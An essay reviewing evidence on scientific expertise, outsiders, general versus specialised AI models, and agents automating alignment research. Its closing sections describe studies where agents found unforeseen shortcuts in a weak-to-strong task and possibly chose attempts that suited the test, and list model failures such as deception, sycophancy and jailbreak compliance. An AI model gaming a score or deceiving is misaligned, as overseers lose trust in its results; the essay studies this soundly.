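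Alternatively, the penalty may reflect prejudice. Undark's *The Many Perils of the 'Pivot Penalty'* (2025), an opinion piece by a scientist who has worked across fields, treats it as a sign of science's bias against people who explore. *Advancing Science by Designing for Surprise* points out that peer reviewers come from the author's own field and that publishing norms favour deference to established ideas.

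Doctoral admissions offer a way to test this. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) reports that applicants who try to change discipline face a penalty even before they have a reputation to lose. A recommendation from someone who publishes in the new discipline seems to remove about three-quarters of that penalty. The switchers who were admitted were less likely to graduate than other students, and no more likely to produce exceptional work. If committees were simply prejudiced, admitted switchers would have had to be unusually good, and should have done better. They may have received less support once they arrived, but lack of preparation probably explains part of their weaker results.

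The economist Benjamin Jones, one of Hill's co-authors, had earlier proposed a cause that doesn't involve prejudice. He argued in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009) that as knowledge accumulates, each generation has more to learn before it can add anything. People can study for longer or specialise more narrowly, and narrow specialists have to work in teams. Jones tested this on records of individual inventors and found that over time they started later, specialised more and worked in larger teams. If he is right, the pivot penalty has grown because someone who changes field now has more to catch up on.

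A language model has already read the literature, but research on mentors suggests that students get something from them that is not in print.

### What mentors pass on

In *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields*, Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020) used records of who had trained whom among nearly 40,000 scientists. They compared students whose mentors later won a major prize with similar students whose mentors had similar records but won nothing. The future prizewinners' students were two to four times as likely to win prizes themselves, join the US National Academy of Sciences or become stars of their field. *Mentorship, memory, and honor*, an article on the neurobiologist Rita Levi-Montalcini, also reports this finding.

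The students who did best mostly worked on their own topics and wrote few papers with their mentors. So they probably gained something other than knowledge of one topic, and it may have been research taste. If so, people can learn research taste from one scientist and use it on a different problem. The comparison is not conclusive, because future prizewinners may attract students who are better in ways that the records don't show, and a famous mentor can also help their careers.

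Learning from several people seems to help too. *Exploring the identity development of the budding neuroscientist at postgraduate level* cites a study of almost 19,000 researchers in which the successful ones had combined ideas from their doctoral and postdoctoral mentors. Wuestman, Frenken and Wanzenböck (2020), in *A genealogical approach to academic success*, followed more than 95,000 scientists in mathematics and related fields, and measured success by how many doctoral students each went on to supervise. Scientists who had more than one supervisor themselves did better on this measure. Those whose supervisors had very different expertise were more likely to supervise many students, but also more likely to supervise none.

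### Specialists from somewhere else

Works in Progress' *The genius of the amateur* makes the usual argument for outsiders, which is that insiders become attached to their theories and are slow to see when those theories need to change. A famous example is the problem of finding longitude at sea, for which the British Parliament offered a prize of up to £20,000 in 1714. Isaac Newton, who advised the prize board, insisted that only an astronomical method could work. John Harrison, a carpenter and clockmaker from Yorkshire, solved the problem with an accurate clock. Harrison was an outsider to astronomy, but he knew a great deal about clocks.

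In *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search*, Jeppesen and Lakhani (2009) studied a modern version of the longitude prize. The company InnoCentive publishes scientific problems from the laboratories of large firms, and anyone may submit a solution for a cash prize, which averaged about $30,000. The firm that supplied the problem judges the entries without knowing who sent them. The firms' own scientists had already failed to solve most of the 166 problems in the study, in some cases for years, and outsiders solved 49 of them.

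Jeppesen and Lakhani asked entrants how far the problem lay from their own expertise, on a scale from 1 (inside it) to 7 (outside it), and compared 39 winners with 281 losers. They report that each step away from the entrant's own field raised the odds of winning by 3.3%. If the figure does refer to odds, the effect is small. An entrant at 7 would have about 21% better odds than one at 1, which would raise a 12% chance of winning to about 14%. But their statistical model usually gives changes in probability, and if 3.3 means percentage points, the entrant at 7 would have about a 20-point higher chance of winning. Either way, the evidence is weak because the margin of error is wide enough that the true effect could be close to zero.

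Other details of the study better show what kind of outsider wins. About 65% of the entrants had doctorates. Entrants who listed fewer scientific interests were somewhat more likely to win, which suggests that specialists did better than generalists. 72.5% of the winners based their entries at least partly on existing solutions, either their own or someone else's. The typical winner was therefore an expert who recognised that a method from one field would work in another. In one example from Jeppesen and Lakhani, a physicist solved a chemical engineering problem by applying the principles of electromagnetism.

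Shi and Evans (2019), in *Science and Technology Advance through Surprise*, looked for the same pattern across science. Their data included nearly 20 million biomedical papers, about 540,000 physics papers and 6.5 million US patents. Their model estimates how likely a set of keywords or cited journals is to appear together, given what researchers had combined before. The novelty of a combination is the negative logarithm of that likelihood, so a one-in-a-million combination scores twice as high as a one-in-a-thousand one.

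They then applied the measure to people. A scientist's career can be surprising if she has published in journals that rarely go together, and a team can be surprising in its mix of backgrounds. Shi and Evans call a paper an *expedition* if its authors publish it in a journal far from anything they have worked on. Expeditions predicted success best. The most surprising ones in biomedicine were 3.5 times as likely as a random paper to be in the most-cited 10% for their year, so about 35% of them were. The pattern was stronger in physics, but patents showed no significant effect. The published version, *Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact* (2023), likewise concludes that surprising advances come most often from scientists who take solutions to a distant field.

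This finding need not contradict the pivot penalty, because the two studies measure different distances. Hill and colleagues compare a paper with its authors' earlier work, while Shi and Evans compare the authors' earlier work with their new audience. A statistician who takes a familiar method to a medical journal may go on citing much the same literature, in which case she has made a small pivot but a long expedition. A statistician who drops statistics for cell biology has made a large pivot and left behind the knowledge that would have made her useful to biologists.

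Peer review also affects the expedition figure, because reviewers in a distant field may reject an outsider's paper unless it is very good. If so, the published expeditions are the best of a much larger number of attempts.

Shi and Evans found that papers that won a Nobel prize combined extremely unusual topics but drew on a less surprising mix of journals than average. They suggest that scientific communities undervalue work that crosses their borders when they give out awards. Another possible explanation is that people who know a field well make many of its greatest discoveries by connecting things within it. Brian Uzzi and colleagues' *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact* (2013) is consistent with either explanation. Among the 17.9 million papers it covers, those that cited mostly very conventional pairs of journals, along with a few unusual ones, were twice as likely as others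 to become highly cited.

### What happens when a star dies

Outsiders may also be rare in a field because nobody wants to challenge its leaders. To test this, *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) studied 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active in research. It compared these scientists' subfields with similar subfields whose eminent scientists were still alive.

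After a star scientist's death, the star's former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield, while everyone else published 8.6% more. The increase among non-collaborators was largest for the most cited papers. The number in the top 1% by citations rose by about 38%, while the number in the bottom quarter did not increase.

The new papers dealt with the subfield's central topics, but the growth came from papers that cited no work from the subfield. Most of the scientists who wrote them had done little or no work in it before. They were mostly experienced scientists who had been working on something else, a point Azoulay and colleagues stress.

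Few of the stars could have used control over grants or journals to keep newcomers out. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 sat on the panels that review grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health, and only three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think it more likely that the presence of an eminent scientist discouraged people from trying to enter the subfield, since newcomers arrived mainly in subfields that had lost an especially accomplished star.

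This is good evidence that insiders sometimes dominate a field for reasons other than knowing more. It does not show that outsiders do better than insiders on average, because scientists who saw no opening in the subfield never entered it. An AI agent would not worry about offending a famous researcher, but it has learned from a literature which that researcher shaped, so it may be just as unlikely to depart from the researcher's assumptions.

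### Average results and best results

The pivot penalty measures how researchers do on average when they move to a new area, while a contest needs only one good answer. Outsiders can therefore do worse than insiders on average and still be more likely, as a crowd, to produce that answer.

Suppose 100 specialists would all attack a problem with the same method, which has a 10% chance of working, while 100 outsiders would each try a different method with a 2% chance. The average specialist is five times as likely to succeed as the average outsider, but the specialists will all succeed or fail together. Asking all 100 specialists therefore still gives a 10% chance of a solution, while asking all 100 outsiders gives an 87% chance that at least one will succeed. Asking more specialists is pointless if specialists have already tried their method and failed, as had happened with most of the InnoCentive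 problems.

Contests also spare outsiders the work of choosing problems and judging solutions, which they are probably worst at. InnoCentive's staff and the firm's scientists chose each problem, described it in two or three pages, and set the criteria for judging solutions. The firm's scientists then judged the entries. Jeppesen and Lakhani consider a clear problem and clear criteria essential to this way of finding solutions. A researcher who moves to a new field usually has to find a worthwhile problem without such help, and may not learn for years whether it was a good choice.

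Entering a contest also carries little risk. On average, about 240 people read the full description of a problem, and about ten submitted a solution after roughly 43 hours' work each. The other 230 could drop out and lose almost nothing if they had no solution to offer. A scientist who moves to a new field and finds that her methods don't work there has already lost much more.

Running many AI attempts at a stated problem resembles the contests Jeppesen and Lakhani studied, in that people choose the problem and the test, the agents supply the methods, and little is lost when an attempt fails. The history of science therefore supports using AI agents as outsiders on crisp tasks. It gives much less support to the idea that they could choose the tasks, since someone with inside knowledge did that in every one of those contests.

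AI agents may also lack the variety that makes a crowd of outsiders useful. InnoCentive's entrants had spent their careers in different fields, whereas copies of one model have had the same training. If each method has a 2% chance of working, 100 agents that all try different methods have an 87% chance of finding a solution, but the chance falls to 18% if they come up with only ten methods between them. Using several models may not be enough, because in the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, an agent running on another company's model made nearly all the same mistakes. On the other hand, a developer can tell one agent to think like a statistician and another to borrow from cryptography. A model that knows two fields could in principle use one to solve a problem in the other, as the physicist did with the chemists' problem, and could do this for thousands of pairs of fields.

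### Whether a young field is easier to enter

Alignment research could be an exception to the pivot penalty. If the penalty comes from the burden of knowledge, outsiders should lose less by moving into a field where there is less to know. Most work on aligning language models is only a few years old, and a capable newcomer could probably read the most important papers in months.

Jones's results only partly support this argument. He found that inventors in areas with more accumulated knowledge were more specialised and worked in larger teams, but had not spent longer in training. By the same logic, people in a young field would not necessarily become useful any sooner, though each of them could cover more of it. Alignment researchers also need to know a lot of machine learning, which is a large field that changes quickly. A physicist who moves into alignment has to learn both subjects, while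 someone who already trains language models has much less to learn.

Outsiders may find it easier to enter a young field. Azoulay and colleagues found that after a star scientist died, fewer newcomers entered subfields whose researchers agreed on questions and methods or mostly worked with one another, though the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Alignment researchers disagree about a great deal, so by this measure their field should be easy to enter, but newcomers may still do poor work. The disagreement also means that alignment has few problems like those InnoCentive published, with a clear statement and a test that experts accept.

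Being an outsider would not be much of an advantage in itself either. Shi and Evans think expeditions into other fields don't predict success in patents because inventors move between subjects so often that it is no longer unusual. Alignment may be similar, since a field this new had to draw most of its first researchers from elsewhere. If so, one more person with a background in physics or philosophy is unlikely to bring a perspective nobody in the field has considered.

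Language models may be reducing the burden of knowledge for people in every field. *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (2026) reports that the average pivot of established authors grew from 0.223 in 2022 to 0.256 in 2025, while junior authors' average stayed about the same. Experienced researchers may be moving further from their earlier work because an AI system can explain an unfamiliar literature to them. But a larger average pivot does not mean that the penalty for pivoting has shrunk, since people may just be more willing to risk it.

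A small literature saves the models little effort and gives them fewer examples of good and bad research to learn from. A human newcomer can make up for that shortage by working with someone who has good judgement, as the students of future prizewinners did.

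## General AI models compared with specialised ones

A developer who wants AI to do alignment research can use the best general model available or train a specialised one. AI researchers have faced the same choice in other subjects since the 1950s, and the prevailing answer has changed more than once.

### From general methods to knowledge and back

In the late 1950s, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon tried to write a program that could solve problems of any kind. Their General Problem Solver compared the current state of a problem with the goal and looked for an action that would reduce the difference. If it could not yet take that action, its next goal was to make the action possible. The biographical chapter *Allen Newell* describes how this program and its predecessor, the Logic Theorist, put human rules of thumb into code. The General Problem Solver could handle puzzles and simple proofs,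 but not work that required extensive specialised knowledge.

Edward Feigenbaum, a former student of Simon's, concluded that a program's power comes mainly from the knowledge it contains about its subject, an idea that became known as the *knowledge principle*. He and his colleagues built *expert systems*, which applied rules collected from specialists to problems such as working out a molecule's structure from laboratory measurements. Feigenbaum thought that adding knowledge helped a program a lot until it was competent, after which searching through possibilities helped about as much as adding more knowledge. Collecting the rules was slow, partly because experts could not put much of what they knew into words.

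In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argued from 70 years of AI research in favour of general methods. Researchers who build in human knowledge tend to plan as if their computing power were fixed. But computing power keeps getting cheaper, and far more of it becomes available in slightly more time than a typical project takes.

Sutton and Feigenbaum disagree less than they seem to. Sutton's lesson is about where a system's knowledge should come from, and a language model that has learned chemistry from millions of documents contains far more chemical knowledge than Feigenbaum's programs did. The history therefore supports letting systems learn their expertise, but does not show that they can work without expertise.

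By 2023, general language models were matching systems built for a single industry. OpenAI's GPT-4 did better on several financial tests than a model Bloomberg had trained largely on financial text. *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI* describes how a prompting method called Medprompt enabled a general model to match or beat specially trained ones on standard medical tests. Medprompt chose relevant worked examples, had the model reason step by step, and combined its answers across different orderings of the options.

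### Programming contests

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares a general model with one that engineers had prepared for programming contests. Both models attempted problems from Codeforces, a contest website, and from the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school students.

OpenAI made the specialised system, o1-ioi, by giving its general model o1 extra training on hard programming problems and adding a contest strategy that people had designed. The strategy split each problem into its scored parts and had the model write thousands of candidate programs. It then grouped programs that gave the same outputs on test inputs, ranked the groups, and submitted up to 50 programs per problem, the limit for human contestants. The later general model, o3, had no such strategy.

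| System | Codeforces rating |
| --- | --- |
| o1 | 1673 |
| o1 with extra training on programming | 1807 |
| The same, rejecting programs that fail the public tests | 2092 |
| The same, with the full contest strategy (o1-ioi) | 2214 |
| o3 | 2724 |

Specialising o1 raised its rating by 541 points, and o3's rating was another 510 points higher. o1-ioi scored 213 out of 600 at the olympiad. o3 later scored about 396 on the same problems, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. OpenAI simply submitted the 50 of o3's 1,024 attempts at each problem that had used the most computation. o3 had also learned part of the strategy by itself. When an answer was hard to check, it often wrote a second, slow but simple program and compared the two programs' results.

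The o3 results show that a model can learn strategies that replace hand-made ones, at least where a computer can mark every attempt. They do not show that a model can manage without training in a field. OpenAI trained o3 with far more computing power than o1, mainly through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and receives rewards for success. The version tested on the olympiad problems had also learned from more recent data.

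Another olympiad result shows how much depends on recognising a good answer. When OpenAI let o1-ioi submit 10,000 programs per problem instead of 50, its score rose from 213 to 362. The model had written programs good enough for a gold medal, but its method for choosing which 50 to submit failed to select them.

Hand-made strategies have remained useful. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) used one to bring an open-weight model to gold-medal standard on the 2025 IOI problems. During the 2026 olympiad, some of the same researchers at NVIDIA ran a system they had trained for such contests. It scored 535.4 points, while the best human contestant scored 498.27, according to *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026).

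Specialised training helped a weak model far more than a strong one. Ficek and colleagues trained two models on worked solutions from a collection of 22,000 problems, and also gave the smaller one some trial-and-error practice. With one attempt at each of the 2025 olympiad problems, the smaller model's score rose from 21.7% to 48.5%, and the larger model's rose from 45.5% to 50.7%. The smaller model therefore passed the larger one's original score, although the larger one uses about 18 times as many parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training) at each step. GLM-5.2, a general model, scored 66.0% without any of this training.

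The worked solutions came from other general models, so the specialised models had learned much of their expertise from general ones. When GLM-5.2 supplied the solutions, the larger model reached 59.4%, still below GLM-5.2's own score.

The larger model also made better use of feedback. Both models submitted ten programs per problem in each of five rounds, and could use the scores from earlier rounds to improve their later programs. After the first round, the larger model was 17 points behind the smaller one, which had received much more contest training. By the fifth, it was 34 points ahead. This resembles the finding that able employees learn a job faster, though the models differed in size and original training as well as in general ability.

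### Medicine, science and education

Specialised models are often smaller and older than the general models they compete with, so many comparisons are unfair to them. The best evidence comes from comparing two versions of one model. *MedMeta* (2026) does this with Google's Gemma and MedGemma, a version that Google trained further on medical material. Both had to write the conclusions of meta-analyses, studies that combine the results of earlier ones. AI judges rated MedGemma's conclusions higher when the models relied on memory, but neither human experts nor AI judges found a significant difference when the models could read the relevant documents. The medical training had apparently improved the model's memory for facts more than its ability to reason about them.

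*PsychiatryBench* shows a similar pattern. MedGemma did very well on multiple-choice questions and on classifying specific disorders, but it scored 81.7% on open-ended plans for a patient's care, against about 96% for the best general models. Extra training can even make a model worse. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a small medical model understood medical jargon less well than its general counterpart and was more overconfident about it.

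Comparisons between unrelated models mostly favour the general ones too. On *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026), a test of reasoning about real experiments, 24 general models averaged 37.3% and four science-specialised models averaged 25.0%. The two education models in *ELBench* (2026) led neither of its education sections, although the general models had no special training in education. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* found most medical models no better than several general ones. But it warns that such results do not show that medical training is ineffective, because the models also differ in size and generation.

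Domain training still has clear advantages in some cases. According to *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications*, MedGemma outperformed much larger general models on medical images. Its small version also cost about 500 times less to run than the most expensive model in the comparison.

Specialised products may also suit their users better. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, had 149 American physicians compare pairs of answers from the clinical tool OpenEvidence and three leading general models, without knowing which system had written each answer. On accuracy, physicians preferred OpenEvidence's answer 25 percentage points more often than its rival's. However, the questions came from OpenEvidence's own users, the company ran the survey, and only about 1% of the physicians it contacted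 completed it. On questions from a separate benchmark, the advantage fell to 14 points. Another study, which took its questions from doctors' use of ChatGPT, found general tools ahead, so each kind of tool did best on questions that people had chosen to ask it.

Feng and colleagues also had the three general models judge the same answers. The models generally agreed with the physicians about which system was best, but not about the order of the rest, and GPT-5.5 tended to favour its own answers. The models' combined rankings had almost no correlation with the physicians'. This measure is crude, because swapping two neighbours in a ranking of four lowers a perfect correlation to 0.67. Still, the result gives some reason to doubt that a model that can answer specialists' questions can also judge answers as specialists do.

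A model's performance also depends on when in its training the specialised material is introduced. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026), by the company DatologyAI, describes experiments with chemistry, music and mathematical proofs. In domains far from ordinary web text, a model whose initial training included the specialised material outperformed a model three times its size whose initial training did not.

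General models' training data already includes most published alignment research, so training a general model on those papers again would probably add little. Private records of how researchers chose and abandoned experiments are more promising, because the existing training data includes few documents like them.

### Human expertise behind the discoveries of 2026

In the second half of 2026, general AI systems produced results that specialists had sought for decades. In the most famous case, mathematicians had not known whether a smooth flow governed by the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, could develop infinite speeds in a finite time. In September, agents running on an unreleased OpenAI model proved that it can if a suitable smooth force acts on the fluid. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), about 10,000 agents in the successful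 group found the proof within 88 hours of the first agents' launch. Their work took at most 880,000 agent-hours, equivalent to 440 years of work for one researcher.

OpenAI's researchers decided which problems the agents worked on. They tried the open Millennium Prize Problems after hearing a rumour that someone had solved two of them. They asked some groups of agents to prove that fluid flows stay smooth and others to disprove it. When a group of nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, the researchers moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes. They also encouraged the groups to try different approaches and passed useful ideas between them. One of the researchers, Dan Roberts, compared their role to that of a bumblebee "cross-pollinating across different groups", according to The New York Times' *OpenAI says it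 solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*.

The mathematical approach came from two specialists in Madrid, Luis Martínez-Zoroa and Diego Córdoba. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, they had learned to combine an infinite sequence of well-behaved solutions into one that blows up. Their method required a force that was not smooth, and the agents found a way to make it smooth. The dominant approach relied on computer simulations, and according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?*, almost nobody else in the field was using the Madrid method.

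How the agents came to use this method is disputed. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had spent about a year extending the same method with help from AI models, including OpenAI's. By 22 August they had a computer-checked proof for the Euler equations with a smooth force. Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI heard of their progress and adopted their method. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work before it was released. Howlett reports in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* that OpenAI says its Euler proof used totally different means, but notes that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof follows a method similar to the pair's.

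OpenAI at first said that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it could not rule this out. It later denied that Buckmaster's prompts from the previous two months had influenced the system, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *AI May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*.

If OpenAI is right, its agents took an unpopular method from the published literature and completed it in days, which strongly supports the claim that a capable model can use a field's written knowledge without a career in the field. The agents may have needed good judgement to choose the method, or there may have been so many of them trying different approaches that one group was bound to try it. If Buckmaster is right, two experts had already chosen the method for them. Those two experts have since removed the need for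 any outside force, again with a lot of help from AI, as Terence Tao describes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* (2026).

Human guidance is easier to see in a December result from Google DeepMind. Its agents proved one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a set of predictions about the statistics of objects called class groups. The mathematician Carlo Pagano guided them, according to Radar Digital's *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture...* (2026). The result doesn't show what the agents would have done with a less expert guide.

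In cryptography, people needed expertise to work out what a result meant. An internal Claude model found a faster quantum algorithm for certain mathematical problems related to lattice cryptography, a kind of encryption meant to resist quantum computers. The Record's *AI "encryption-breaking" discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026) reports that a computer checked the proofs. The check confirmed the theorems but did not show whether anyone's data was in danger. A panel of cryptographers judged in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack does not break the main American standards, but expected it to improve.

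There are no such proofs in biology. In September, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial system that scientists adapted for editing genes. A month later, nobody knew what it did. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a former doctoral researcher at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that his team had shared with Claude, according to CNN's *Anthropic's "Claude-led" CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026). He did not allege deliberate copying, but suspected that people had guided the search more than Anthropic implied. Anthropic says that it does not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team cannot read them.

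### What general models have practised

These systems are general in that the same model can also summarise a contract or plan a holiday. But developers train them heavily on mathematics and code, where a computer can check millions of attempts. A proof or a gold medal may therefore come from general ability, intensive practice in one field, or both. For example, OpenAI describes o3 as the general model in its comparison with o1-ioi, but o3 may well have had more practice at programming.

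Developers also choose which skills to improve. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) describes how the Chinese company Moonshot optimised its Kimi K3 model for long programming tasks carried out by agents, and concludes that "specialization is manufactured, not accidental". In the paper's comparison, different models lead at designing web pages, working on large collections of code, and carrying out tasks through a command line. A model that leads at one of these tasks may do so because its developer trained it more on that task.

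To separate ability from practice, researchers would have to train two copies of a model identically, give one extra practice in mathematics, and compare them in a field where neither had practised. Users of commercial models cannot do this because developers rarely disclose what they trained on. The education results come closest to such a test, since the general models there did better without special training. However, their initial training included many textbooks and lesson plans, so they already had knowledge of the subject.

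The experiment by Kirgis and colleagues is evidence for the opposite view, because its agents were good at engineering, which developers train intensively, but bad at research. They ran on weaker models than the one that solved Navier–Stokes, so newer agents may do better. The experiment still shows that skill at engineering can develop well ahead of skill at research.

Practice at coding should directly help AI models build and run alignment experiments, including those in which agents try to raise a safety score. It is less clear that this practice helps them decide what the score should measure, because developers don't have a large supply of correct answers to that question.

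### Whether one factor explains benchmark scores

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists take this as evidence of a general factor of intelligence. AI models show the same pattern. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), a single factor accounts for 75% of the variation in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) gives a figure of 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks, compared with the 40% to 60% usually reported for people.

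The size and number of factors found depend on the method. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) describes one study of 591 models that found a general factor accounting for about 66% of the variation, and another of 29 models that found separate factors for language modelling, comprehension and reasoning.

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, tested how much such a factor can predict, using 96 configurations of recent models that all had scores on the same twelve benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks imitate paid work or tasks that require several steps with tools. Zhu tried to predict each model's score on one of these four from its scores on the other eleven benchmarks. A simple average accounted for 77% of the variation, and a prediction from three factors accounted for 81%. Models' overall scores can therefore predict most of the variation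 in their results on a new benchmark of this kind.

This supports the view that general ability matters, but the cause of the pattern is unclear. If children aged 4 to 16 took tests of vocabulary, arithmetic and running, their scores would rise together because older children do better at all three, even though learning to run does not teach arithmetic. Newer AI models have a similar advantage over older ones. Zhu found that release date accounted for about half of the variation in the main factor. After adjusting for date, that factor's share of the variation common to the benchmarks fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, but with so few models, the true change could be anything from a small rise to a fall of 33 percentage points.

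Differences in developers' budgets could also produce a general factor. A developer with ten times the budget can buy more training in mathematics, programming and medicine, so its model will score higher in all three than a poorer rival's, even if practice in one subject doesn't improve performance in the others. Correlations between scores cannot distinguish this effect from an ability that carries over from one subject to another.

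Models can also have large gaps between their abilities despite a strong general factor. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reports a correlation of only 0.04 between scores on HumanEval, a programming test, and MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of general knowledge. Some of the study's correlations are based on as few as five models. And if most of the models score near the maximum on the programming test, restriction of range would weaken the correlation, as it does among employees a company has already selected.

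The benchmarks in these studies also limit how the factor can be interpreted. Zhu's twelve benchmarks cover academic knowledge, scientific programming, finding information in long documents, following instructions and paid work. None requires a model to choose a research question or to judge beforehand whether an experiment is worth running. A high overall score may correlate with good research taste, but these studies cannot show this because none of their tests measures it.

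## AI agents on alignment problems that can be scored

High scores on general benchmarks are at best indirect evidence that a model can do alignment research. Two studies from Anthropic's Fellows Program, published in April and August 2026, tested this more directly by giving agents real alignment problems and automatically scoring every attempt, so the agents could use the scores to improve later attempts. In both studies, the agents scored well above human researchers. The implications for expertise depend on what the human researchers were allowed to do and what the agents already knew.

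### Weak-to-strong supervision

People may one day have to train AI systems that understand a subject better than they do. Some of the answers they give a system will be wrong, and they will want it to learn what they intended without copying their mistakes. Researchers can study a small version of this problem with *weak-to-strong supervision*, in which a weak model takes the place of the people and labels the training examples that a stronger model learns from.

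In the April study, Wen and colleagues had both models judge which of two chatbot replies was better. The teacher had about 0.5 billion parameters and the student about 4 billion. The measure of success was the *performance gap recovered*:

(student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (student's score if trained on correct labels − teacher's score)

Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time, and the student would be right 80% of the time if it learned from correct labels. A student that learns from the teacher and is right 64.6% of the time recovers 4.6 of the 20 points between them, for a score of 0.23. A student that is right 79.4% of the time scores 0.97. A score of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and 1 means it does as well as it would have with correct labels.

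Calculating this score requires correct labels, which the experimenters kept on a separate server. Nobody would have a full set of correct labels for a system that knew more than any person, so developers could not improve a method by repeatedly scoring it on the real problem. They would have to develop a method on questions with known answers and trust it on the rest. Anthropic hopes that a sufficiently general method could then help train agents to judge fuzzier work, such as research plans.

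### Nine agents and two researchers

Two of the study's researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers. One method trained the student on all the teacher's labels, and another used only the labels the teacher was confident about. The best of the four recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, a total of 800 hours across all nine, and recovered 0.97. The agents' work cost about $18,000.

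Each agent had its own workspace, a forum where it could read the others' findings, and access to the scoring server. Each also received a deliberately vague starting direction, such as using tools that examine a model's internal workings or giving some training examples more weight than others. The agents then chose their own ideas and experiments.

The comparison favours the agents in several ways. The researchers were tuning published methods to provide a baseline, while the agents could invent new ones. If the researchers worked eight hours a day, they put in 112 hours between them, about a seventh of the agents' total. The agents could also submit as many attempts as they liked, so some of the 0.97 may come from picking attempts that happened to suit the test questions. Two researchers with 800 hours and the same freedom might have scored much higher than 0.23. But their time would have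 cost $120,000 at the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues later paid their human participants.

The agents designed methods and diagnosed failures rather than only trying things at random. One method estimated how likely each of the teacher's labels was to be wrong, using the teacher's confidence and the student's predictions. It trained the student on the corrected labels, then used the improved student to correct them again. This recovered 0.78. When an attempt failed, an agent could read the training records, find a wrong setting, and fix it instead of dropping the idea. The agents succeeded with several approaches that Wen and colleagues had expected to fail, so the experts' hunches would have been a poor guide in those cases.

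People still influenced the result. When a second team of nine agents started without separate directions, its members soon settled on similar ideas and recovered much less, though still almost three times the researchers' 0.23. In preliminary runs, more detailed guidance made agents do worse, whether it was a fixed sequence of steps or a list of specific ideas that Claude had written in advance. The agents seem to have needed variety more than instruction, but each condition had only one team, so chance could explain part of the difference.

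Wen and colleagues also chose the problem, the models, the data and the measure of success. They tried to remove shortcuts from the data, but the agents found others that nobody had predicted. In mathematics, for example, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it could ignore the teacher. People had to decide that this did not count as a solution.

### Whether the methods worked elsewhere

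Wen and colleagues took two of the agents' methods from the chat task and applied them to judging mathematical answers and computer code. The better method recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in code, still twice as much as the best method the researchers had tuned for code. The other recovered 0.75 in mathematics but made results worse in code. This second method relied on the student's predictions before training, which were much less accurate for code than for mathematics.

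In a trial on Claude Sonnet 4, one of Anthropic's commercial models, the agents' method raised the score by only half a point, which could easily be chance. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reported that the results had "vanished in production". The trial tested only one method and one simple way of reading the model's preferences. Anthropic's summary calls that method the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as the label-correcting method, which had recovered 0.78 on the small models. The method that reached 0.97 may therefore be untested on a commercial model.

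Wen and colleagues suspect they failed to draw out what Sonnet 4 knew. They also say the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data used to develop them. Researchers who have often moved methods from small models to large ones may learn which kinds of idea still work on large ones. The agents worked only on small models, so they could not learn this.

### Ten alignment failures

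In the August study, agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct bad behaviour in other models. In the paper's original title, automated researchers could "reliably" mitigate alignment failures. The revised title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), drops that word and limits the claim to failures that researchers already know how to measure. Two of the three researchers had also worked on the April study, so the August study is not an independent replication, although both teams have published their code.

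The ten failures included deception, sycophancy, compliance with jailbreaks, invented claims, social bias and privacy violations. Chen and colleagues defined each as a specific behaviour. Deception, for example, meant that a model under pressure contradicted knowledge it had already demonstrated. For each failure, they chose a model of 2 to 7 billion parameters with plenty of room to improve.

Each run began with four agents surveying the published research. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent read the survey and the results so far, chose a method, and described it in a short paper before seeing how well it worked. Another AI system checked the code, the agent trained the target model for about half an hour, and a separate program scored the model. The agents were not allowed to train on the benchmarks or copy the behaviour of a stronger model.

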